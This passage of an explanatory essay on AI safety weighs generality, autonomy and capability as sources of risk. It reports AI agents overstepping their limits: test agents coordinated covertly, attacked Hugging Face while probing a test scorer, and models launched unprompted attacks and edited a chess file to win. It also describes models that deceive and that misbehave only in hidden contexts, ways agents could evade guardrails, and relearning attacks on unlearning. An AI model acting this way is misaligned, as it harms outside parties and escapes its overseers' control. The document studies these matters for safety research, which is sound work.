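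Giordani proposes that the harmful tendencies were there from the start, and that fine-tuning wears away the later training that suppressed them. He compared a Qwen model before it was trained to follow instructions safely, after that training, and after further training on insecure code. The first and last versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the middle version gave it a much lower one. He also found that training on identical code often changed the weights in unrelated or opposing directions, depending on whether the request gave an educational purpose. His evidence comes from one family of models, and he doesn't claim that the weight changes prove the cause.

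If Giordani is right, breadth contributes to the problem early in training. A model trained on a large part of human writing learns to continue threats and cruel remarks, and later training has to suppress this tendency. A network trained only on chess games has no such tendency to revert to.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well but did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example. But they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. The damage is therefore uneven but partly predictable, so developers might be able to work out where to look for it.

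The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen sets of examples and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training examples. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

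If a model deceives on half the questions before training and on three-quarters afterwards, its deception rate has risen by half of the maximum possible increase, so its Δ is 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and sets of examples, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on harmless answers to the same requests had almost no effect.

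These averages call for some caution. The worst-affected model also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The least-affected model has an unusual design, so the fine-tuning method may have changed less of it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run.

Their results for insecure code show how much the choice of questions matters. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no bad answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the answers matters too. Differences in length explained most of the almost immediate recovery that a few good examples seemed to produce in its first experiments. Once the lengths matched, repeated training could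 make the same model misbehave, recover and misbehave again.

Changes that spread beyond the trained task also make the testing problem worse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless examples. The resulting models all looked fine on the standard questions, whatever the mixture. But when a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) set up a coding context, they gave bad answers, and did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. A developer who ran only the standard test would have approved all of these models.

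### Agents that leave the task

The models in those experiments only answered questions. A general agent can also act, and it may reach its goal in a way nobody expected.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its agents could carry out cyberattacks. From 11 to 13 July, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

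METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

This resembles the reward hacking described earlier, except that the victim was a real company with no part in the test. The agents' goal was narrow, but their domain included other people's computers and one another. OpenAI could still contain the agents once it understood what had happened, but the attack had ended a week earlier, so the ability to switch them off did not protect Hugging Face.

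The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models in a fully simulated setting. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed unprompted attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Institute ran Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the figure doesn't show how the public version behaves. The figure also counts only completed attacks. Astra, the stronger model, completed more unrequested attacks than Sol, which may have been because it attempted them more often or because it tried about as often and succeeded more.

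### What a narrow system cannot notice

A general system's knowledge can also prevent harm. Suppose a shop uses a narrow program to set the price of bottled water, and demand jumps after an earthquake. The program raises the price because it has data on sales and prices but not on the earthquake or people's need for water. A general system could know why demand had jumped and ask the owner before charging more.

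The drug-design software that proposed toxic molecules is a real example. The program represented toxicity only as a number, so it could not refuse its users' request. A general model can recognise what such a request is for and refuse it, which gives some protection even though users can often get round refusals.

General systems may also need less detailed instructions about a goal. Marklund and colleagues argued that a safe proxy may have to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. A language model has already learned much of this from text. Someone who asks it to paint a car pink doesn't have to tell it to leave the neighbours' cars alone, whereas the designers of a narrow painting robot have to build that in.

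The controls in the insecure-code experiment offer some support for this. Models learned different things from identical code depending on the reason the request gave for it. The tendency of training to spread could also help developers. If lessons about honesty in one subject carry over to others, developers don't have to teach honesty separately for every task. The recoveries in *An Emergent Mirage* suggest that good behaviour can spread as well as bad, though perhaps no more permanently.

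Simple checks can also catch mistakes. A general model reading Knight's error emails might have alerted somebody, but checking the order count would have worked too and would have been much easier to test. Generality helps most with harms that the checks' designers didn't foresee.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Researchers who worry about loss of control usually reply that a system can understand what someone wants and still do something else. A con artist, for example, has to understand his victim's wishes to exploit them. Similarly, rewarding a model for approval teaches it what people approve of, but doesn't ensure that it will do those things when nobody is checking.

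Current models provide evidence on both sides. In Thorstad's example, GPT-4o refused to spread tumours for research and gave reasons that a chess engine could not. Domingues and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning had the least effect on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The average Δ on these questions did not exceed 0.176 for any model, so most of the models' caution about them remained.

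Their results for deception are much less encouraging. Before any harmful training, the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception questions. The researchers had chosen questions likely to bring out deception, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But they show that a model can discuss honesty fluently and still often be dishonest.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the models that edited the chess file are also evidence against the hopeful view, but it is hard to know how strong that evidence is. The chess models, for instance, may have misjudged what was acceptable. Better understanding would help with that kind of mistake, but not with a model that knew its action was unwelcome and went ahead.

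A general system's ability to explain itself also brings both benefits and risks. The policing study cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's step-by-step account of its reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer. It also cites a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. Readers can therefore find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong. Still, the model that called its own decisions "bold" described itself accurately, so self-reports can contain information. Testers should check them against behaviour, as Betley's team did.

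Khlaaf raises a different objection, which would apply even to a system that understood and faithfully followed its instructions. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people or their surroundings, and a system can do exactly what its owner intends and still cause harm. For example, someone who reverses the toxicity penalty on purpose wants toxic molecules, so safety requires a system that sometimes refuses its user, or people outside the system who can stop the user's plan.

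### Breadth, autonomy and training

To see which of these difficulties come from breadth, it helps to imagine changing one property at a time.

A general model without autonomy would answer one question and stop, so it could not have broken into Hugging Face by itself. But its makers still could not list the conditions in which it would be used, and fine-tuning could still change its answers on unrelated subjects. Most experiments on this effect, known as emergent misalignment, measured only written answers, which don't require autonomy.

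An agent that knew only about computer security could probably still have broken in if it were as skilled as OpenAI's agents and had the same access to the internet. Breadth may have helped the agents organise themselves through written messages, but the attack depended mainly on autonomy and on a domain full of computers.

Changes in training spread because a general model has many unrelated abilities and present methods store them in the same weights. People are general too, but a programmer who spends a month writing insecure code doesn't usually come to believe that machines should enslave humanity. This suggests that generality makes such spreading possible but not inevitable. Khlaaf observes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, and this also applies to narrow neural networks.

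Of these difficulties, the lack of stated operating conditions is the most clearly due to breadth. Even so, societies routinely license people, who are also general systems. A driving test covers a few roads on one day, and no examiner checks whether the candidate would drive into a crowd to save time. The test works because examiners know from long experience how people who can drive safely on those roads behave on others. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture, so success on a hard task is weak evidence of success on an easier one.

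## Whether the danger lies in generality, autonomy or capability

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were general, autonomous and very capable. Some researchers think loss of control requires all three properties, and that people could therefore safely build systems that lack any one of them. Others would keep systems general and capable but give them no goals. Lawmakers face a similar choice, because a rule has to specify which systems it covers.

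### The three-property view

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes reading the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks, or capability. He argues that only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and that a machine that did so could replace people instead of helping them.

He explains why people would lose control of such a machine by imagining a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. She can still give orders, but she can't follow what anyone is doing. The analogy also suggests why removing one property might help. Staff without autonomy would wait for her approval at each step, narrow staff could run only one department, and incompetent staff would make mistakes that she could catch.

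Casper and colleagues use the same scheme in the Singapore Consensus. They consider AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower easy to control. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither autonomous nor general, and the lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor capable. They also judge that a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because, although autonomous and capable, it would not be general.

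Aguirre builds a system of rules on the three properties. Developers of a system strong in all three would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault. Those who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability. He also proposes licensing:

- A system strong in one property might need a safety case before release, depending on its use.
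- A system strong in two would need registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release.
- A system strong in all three would need government approval before training, and an off switch that nobody could remove.

He doesn't claim that systems with only one or two of the properties are harmless. He compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, and contrasts this with keeping a pet tiger.

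### Eight combinations

Three properties, each strong or weak, give eight combinations, and real systems come close to all of them.

| Strong in | Example | Most likely serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Apple's older Siri voice assistant | Little beyond misheard requests |
| Autonomy | Robotic lawn mower; Knight Capital's order router | Accidents |
| Generality | Small language model that only chats | Bad advice |
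| Capability | AlphaFold 3; the toxic-molecule software | Misuse |
| Autonomy and generality | AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let GPT-4 plan and act in a loop | Accidents in many kinds of task |
| Autonomy and capability | Racing drone that beats human champions | Accidents; military misuse |
| Generality and capability | Claude Fable 5.2 answering questions without tools | Misuse |
| All three | OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | All of these, and possibly loss of control |

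Aguirre's classification is rough. He counts a system as strongly capable if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, so a pocket calculator would qualify. He also counts MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, as strongly general, although it, like AlphaZero, is broad only in its training method.

The table fits the view fairly well for loss of control, because only the last row contains AI agents that attacked outsiders without being instructed to. But the self-driving car is a convenient example of a safe narrow system, because its domain includes roads and pedestrians but not the company's staff or its own software. A network security program's domain includes the computer it runs on, so low generality would not make the risk negligible.

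A narrow program can be hard to stop if it can copy itself. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and it spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. Administrators needed days to clear it. The worm could not learn or plan, and people regained control, so this was not loss of control in the full sense.

Capability alone can make a system dangerous if people misuse it. Aguirre accepts in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. If licensing tiers depended only on how many of the three properties a system has, the virology system would be in the same tier as the lawn mower. Autonomy alone can also be enough to cause accidents, as Knight Capital's losses show.

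The view also depends on a missing property staying missing. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. AutoGPT added autonomy to GPT-4 by wrapping the model in a fairly simple program, but nobody could make a chess engine general that way. A system that lacks only autonomy is therefore less securely limited than one that lacks only generality, unless its owners also control the software around it.

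### A general system without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants AI systems to keep their generality but lose their agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three pillars: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence (knowledge and reasoning). They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

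Bengio and colleagues treat narrow training as a way to limit intelligence, and do not count generality as one of these pillars. They think narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that several of them could collude.

One test for goal-directedness is whether a system favours one outcome over another. A chess program does, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not, but it would if its developers gave one category twice as much weight as another. A language model trained only to predict text has no goal of its own, although it can imitate people who have goals. Later training on human approval usually adds preferences.

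Their alternative is called Scientist AI. It would be able to answer questions on any subject, but its only action would be to report probabilities. It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories about causes and effects that could explain the available data D. As in Solomonoff induction, each theory T gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if its description is long:

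P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−length of T in bits)

The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories could explain the early data on a new drug. The first is 10 bits long, gives the data a probability of 0.1, and predicts that 1% of patients will have a dangerous reaction. The second is 13 bits long, gives the data a probability of 0.4, and predicts that 40% will. The second theory's three extra bits divide its weight by eight and its better fit multiplies it by four, so it ends up with half the weight of the first. Averaging the predictions with weights of two-thirds and one-third gives an estimated risk of 14%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%.

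Nobody can calculate this average exactly when there are very many theories, so a neural network would approximate it. Bengio and colleagues designed the training so that only one set of answers is best, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. They therefore expect the system to become safer as it becomes more accurate. Optimising harder for a flawed proxy goal can instead make a system less safe, as Goodhart's law suggests.

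Scientist AI's training data also differ from a language model's. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The data would record only that the company made this statement on a certain date. The system would assess separately whether the product is safe. It could then explain why people lie without learning to imitate their lying.

A prediction can still influence what it predicts. A published election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect on events.

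They propose that scientists could ask it for hypotheses and experiments, researchers could use it to help build more intelligent systems safely, and companies could use it as a guardrail on AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. It would need to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might evade it. A narrow guardrail would be a poor match for a general agent, because it would miss harms outside its domain.

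*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet. The bet succeeds if developers can make AI systems increasingly capable of explanation and prediction without also producing an agent.

### Progress on Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, to develop the idea. In July 2026 it released a mathematical argument for the safety of the system's central part, the Predictor, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue in four steps:

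1. Training uses a fixed set of data, and the effects of the Predictor's answers never feed back into it.
2. To be dangerous behind a guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.
3. Such patterns are rare among the possible Predictors, and training never rewards them directly.
4. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

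Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is 10^(−20). But a network produces all its answers from the same weights, so one error about how a virus spreads could distort all 20. The proof therefore has to rely on more detailed assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are.

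The guardrail in this design compares giving an answer with staying silent. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of harm if the system answers and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that people choose. If answering raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3, so the guardrail blocks the answer when α is 2 and allows it when α is 3. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives almost the same difference. The rule therefore limits how many times likelier an answer makes a rare harm, but it doesn't set a fixed ceiling on the total risk.

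Bengio and colleagues say the argument doesn't cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They give requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but no finished method. They also say someone could still use the Predictor as part of an agent.

The full system was still in development in July 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing its core components. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. In the 2025 proposal, the first guardrail would be a fine-tuned version of such a model. That would be quicker than training Scientist AI from scratch, but the guardrail could keep that model's tendencies toward imitation and approval-seeking,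 which the full design is meant to avoid.

### The debate about tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI, he distinguished tools from agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a far more intelligent system could work the same way. It would find the action that best served some purpose and show the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent would carry out the action.

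Yudkowsky replied later that year that route planning makes this look too easy. Drivers know what matters about a route, so a map and a travel time are enough. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, and the program would have to choose a few to show. To choose well, it would need a way to identify the ones people would care about, which is much of what makes it hard to give an agent the right goal.

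Scientist AI partly answers this objection, because a user or guardrail can ask about particular harms instead of relying on the system's summary. But somebody still has to think of the harm, or trust the system's understanding of a broad word such as "harm".

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safer, agents will outperform them. An agent can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person, and in fast markets that delay alone could make the tool useless. Agents may also be better at thinking, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

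As Gwern expected, companies have so far turned chat models into agents and given them a fast-growing number of tools. This doesn't show that the trend is unavoidable. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change the incentive behind it by making it expensive to own agents that are also general and highly capable. Bengio and colleagues also dispute that scientific work needs agents trained by reward, because probability estimates can show which experiment would be most informative. It is still unclear whether a system that only makes such estimates could keep up with agents.

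### Dangerous plans from a system that wants nothing

A system might also produce a dangerous plan without having any goal. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac gives an example in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). A very powerful language model can only answer questions, and someone asks it how to get a large number of paperclips. An extremely effective answer is a short program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out its suggestions. When the person runs the program, they create an agent, although the model itself has no goal. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from the search for highly effective answers, and that agents are one form of that danger.

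The argument applies only if something selects answers for how well they would work. A model that has only learned to predict text gives likely answers, which are often mediocre, while a model that developers have rewarded for success is much closer to Veedrac's example. Scientist AI is designed to avoid this selection, since its training rewards accurate answers regardless of their effects.

But the system's users can add the selection themselves. Someone could write 1,000 plans, ask the system for each plan's chance of success and keep the one with the highest estimate. This is best-of-n sampling, with the estimated chance of success as the score. A program that generated the plans, queried the system and carried out the selected plan would be an agent built around a system without goals.

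Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail in response to this danger. It could block harmful plans in a company's own product, but someone with a private copy of the system could remove the guardrail. Removing a system's goals therefore protects much better against what the system might pursue by itself than against the goals of its users.

### How lawmakers choose a property

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", a category based mainly on capability. By default, the category includes any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Aguirre gives an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which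 would put it above the threshold.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough test for generality, under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines also list examples of models too narrow to count, such as those that only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A narrow system can still fall under other parts of the EU's AI Act, which regulate high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Autonomy has a smaller role, as one of several criteria the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

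The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, based its reporting rules on computing power and subject matter. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order would have covered a model trained on DNA with 10^24 operations, but that model would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose in Europe. The US approach was better suited to the danger from biological design tools, and Aguirre cites it as a precedent for stricter treatment of his virology system.

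Regulators use computing power because they can measure it before anyone tests the model. But it is an imperfect sign of capability and becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 10^24 in five years, well below the reporting threshold in the US order.

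### Which harms go with which property

The risk of losing control of a system depends most on whether it pursues a goal autonomously and is capable enough to overcome resistance. Generality adds to the risk mainly because a general system's domain almost always includes people, money and computers. A narrow system whose domain includes them can pose some of the same risk, so what a system can represent and affect is a better guide to the danger than the number of tasks it performs.

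Misuse depends on the system's capability in a dangerous subject. Autonomy makes misuse easier because an attacker can leave more of the work to the system. Generality matters most when the attacker is a novice.

In accidents, autonomy mostly affects how much damage a system does before anyone steps in, while generality affects how many failures testers miss. Greater capability can reduce ordinary mistakes, but it also leads people to trust systems with more important work.

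None of the three properties reliably predicts the combined effects of many systems. The fast trading programs in the 2010 crash were autonomous and narrow, while the chatbot that reduced freelance writers' earnings was general and had little autonomy. In both cases the harm depended heavily on how widely people used the systems and what they used them for.

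## Whether powerful systems can be kept narrow

A policy of building only narrow systems helps only if such systems can do difficult work and stay narrow. The best models at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). Companies may build broad models just because they can sell one model to many customers. But breadth may also help a system learn, in which case developers who wanted a strong narrow system might have to build a general one first.

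### Learning a hard skill on its own

Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task based on parity, meaning whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has four control bits followed by 64 task bits, and each control bit has its own set of four task bits. If only one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of its set. If all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four sets. The network must learn from examples which bits belong to which set.

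Parity is hard to learn because a partial solution is no more accurate than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still gets half the answers wrong, because the last bit reverses the answer half the time.

The researchers trained 40 networks, each with different random starting weights, on a mixture of the four simple subtasks and the hard one. Within two billion samples, 27 of the 40 learned the hard subtask, usually within the first 200 million. Of 40 networks trained on the hard subtask alone, none learned it within two billion samples, even though they saw five times as many examples of it.

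The likely explanation is that the parity of 16 bits can be computed from the parities of four smaller groups of those bits. A network that has learned the simple subtasks in its first layer only has to combine four results in its second. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room for this two-step method, learned the hard subtask in only 19 of 40 cases and took much longer.

The networks that failed had plenty of evidence. There are about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, and a wrong choice fits a random example half the time, so 60 examples would almost certainly rule out every choice but the right one. Training could not find that choice even with two billion examples. Choosing four bits out of 64 is far easier because there are only about 635,000 possibilities. A restricted hypothesis space reduces the evidence a learner needs, as the earlier bound shows, but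 does not ensure that training will find the answer.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. The extra training was also not very broad, since it consisted of four easier versions of the same problem. Developers of a narrow system could teach it component skills this way without teaching it unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

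### Specialists and general models

Many real domains don't seem to need broad training. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of molecules but can't write text, and neural networks that forecast the weather learn from decades of weather records. Michaud and colleagues note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text either. In all these domains, people have large amounts of data about what the system has to predict. A general model that needs a protein structure can run a specialised program, much as Fable 5.2 can run Stockfish.

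In programming contests, a general model overtook a specialised one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by training its general model o1 further on programming and adding a procedure that generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the human field.

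OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, with a much simpler way of choosing submissions. It scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing the answers. OpenAI had also used much more computing power to train o3 than o1, so the result doesn't show how much o3 gained from being general and how much from being newer.

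By late 2026 a specialised system had outscored every human contestant on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe training Nvidia's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra further on contest problems and adding a procedure that submits solutions in batches and uses the scores to improve the next batch. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

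The procedure may explain much of this success. On single attempts at the previous year's problems, the general model GLM 5.2 scored 66.0% of the points, while two specialised models from the same project scored 50.7% and 48.5%. Anyone could use a similar procedure with a general model.

These specialists are also not narrow in the sense that matters most for safety. They started as general models and, like the complaint-sorting model described earlier, probably keep much of what they learned from text. The solutions they learned from were also written by a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Further training on one task can do more than hide a model's other skills. It can also change the model's behaviour on other tasks, as happened in the insecure-code experiments.

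### Cutting skills out of a network

Developers could instead train a general model and then remove the skills they don't want. The most direct method is pruning, which deletes some of a network's units. It would work perfectly if each skill had its own units.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share units in a network. They trained a network on two separate families of parity tasks, then deleted units, starting with those that mattered least to the first family. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining often restored part of the second.

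They got a cleaner separation by first training the network further on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty added to its errors:

penalty = λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of unit g), summed over all units g

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training shrinks all of a unit's weights towards zero unless the unit reduces errors on the wanted skill enough to offset its share of the penalty. After this training, the researchers could not recover the second skill however many units they deleted.

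The results were less clear when the researchers tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning and retraining it took less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to copy a larger model. However, deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no distinct set of Python units. The researchers did not measure what else the pruned model could do, so it may have become smaller without becoming much narrower.

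Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried the reverse, removing the ability to write code while keeping everything else. They scored each unit by dividing its importance for code by its importance for other text, then deleted the units with the highest scores. In the largest model of one family, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%, while a 35% reduction on code came with a reduction of about 5% on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. An image classifier's ability to recognise birds could be removed with fairly little effect on its other abilities. The extent to which pruning can narrow a model therefore depends on how much the unwanted skill overlaps with the ones its owner wants to keep.

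### Unlearning and filtering

Unlearning means retraining a finished model to make it bad at a chosen subject. In RMU, a widely used method, developers train the model so that text on that subject produces random-looking activity inside the network, while activity on other text stays much the same.

The effect often disappears with further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several methods on knowledge related to biological weapons, and nearly all the lost performance returned within 200 steps of further training. For the older methods, training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless data could bring back what a model was supposed to have forgotten. A common explanation is that unlearning makes only a shallow change to the model and leaves the knowledge in place.

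Some newer unlearning methods last longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduced how much knowledge of biology and cybersecurity came back. A company can also repeat the unlearning after each round of training if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it can't do this to copies that other people have downloaded.

Because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests intervening in the training data instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (short fragments of text). Their stricter filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of those in the main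 training set. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects, but no better than chance on questions about the missing material when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, so that an article about growing vegetables can stay in without its sentence on food poisoning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model had 1.8 billion weights, and an unfiltered model could have matched its skill at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the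 figure was about 1/30. One filtered model answered a medical question by saying that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Token-filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. After training to do so, they refused new ones about twice as often as an unfiltered model did.

Developers can also combine these approaches. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* trains a new network to copy a model that has gone through unlearning, and Rathi and Radford report that the copy can match a model that never saw the unwanted data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers unwanted knowledge into designated weights during training so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. In the paper's tests, this method harmed other knowledge less than filtering did, but it took some extra computation.

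In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared several methods under the same attack. Their own method starts with document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need to make each model predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the right answer, so a larger increase means more lost knowledge.

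| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions | Increase in loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, the model with unlearning seemed to have the least medical knowledge, but the attacker needed only slightly more text to restore it than for the model with filtering alone. A test of the released model would therefore have been misleading. Suppression increased the text needed for the attack about 20-fold, to two million tokens, which is still only about as much as twenty novels.

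Filtering looks much weaker here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, where it withstood 300 million tokens. But Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once a model could predict medical articles well, which may partly reflect familiarity with their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. Their models were also larger and had trained on far more text, so the token counts are not directly comparable.

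### General models with a subject missing

These filtered models are still general models, each lacking one subject, and a general model can often make up for missing knowledge by reading. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no defence the researchers tested held up when a model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

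This weakness matters less for material that is easy to find, since an attacker who can give an agent a search engine can also use one directly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could even use the weakness, by filtering its model's training data and then letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material.

Filtering is better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Many users don't need a model that knows virology. But to stop a model from representing its operators, developers would have to remove what it knows about people, computers and money. That knowledge appears in most human writing, and most office work depends on it.

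### Many narrow services together

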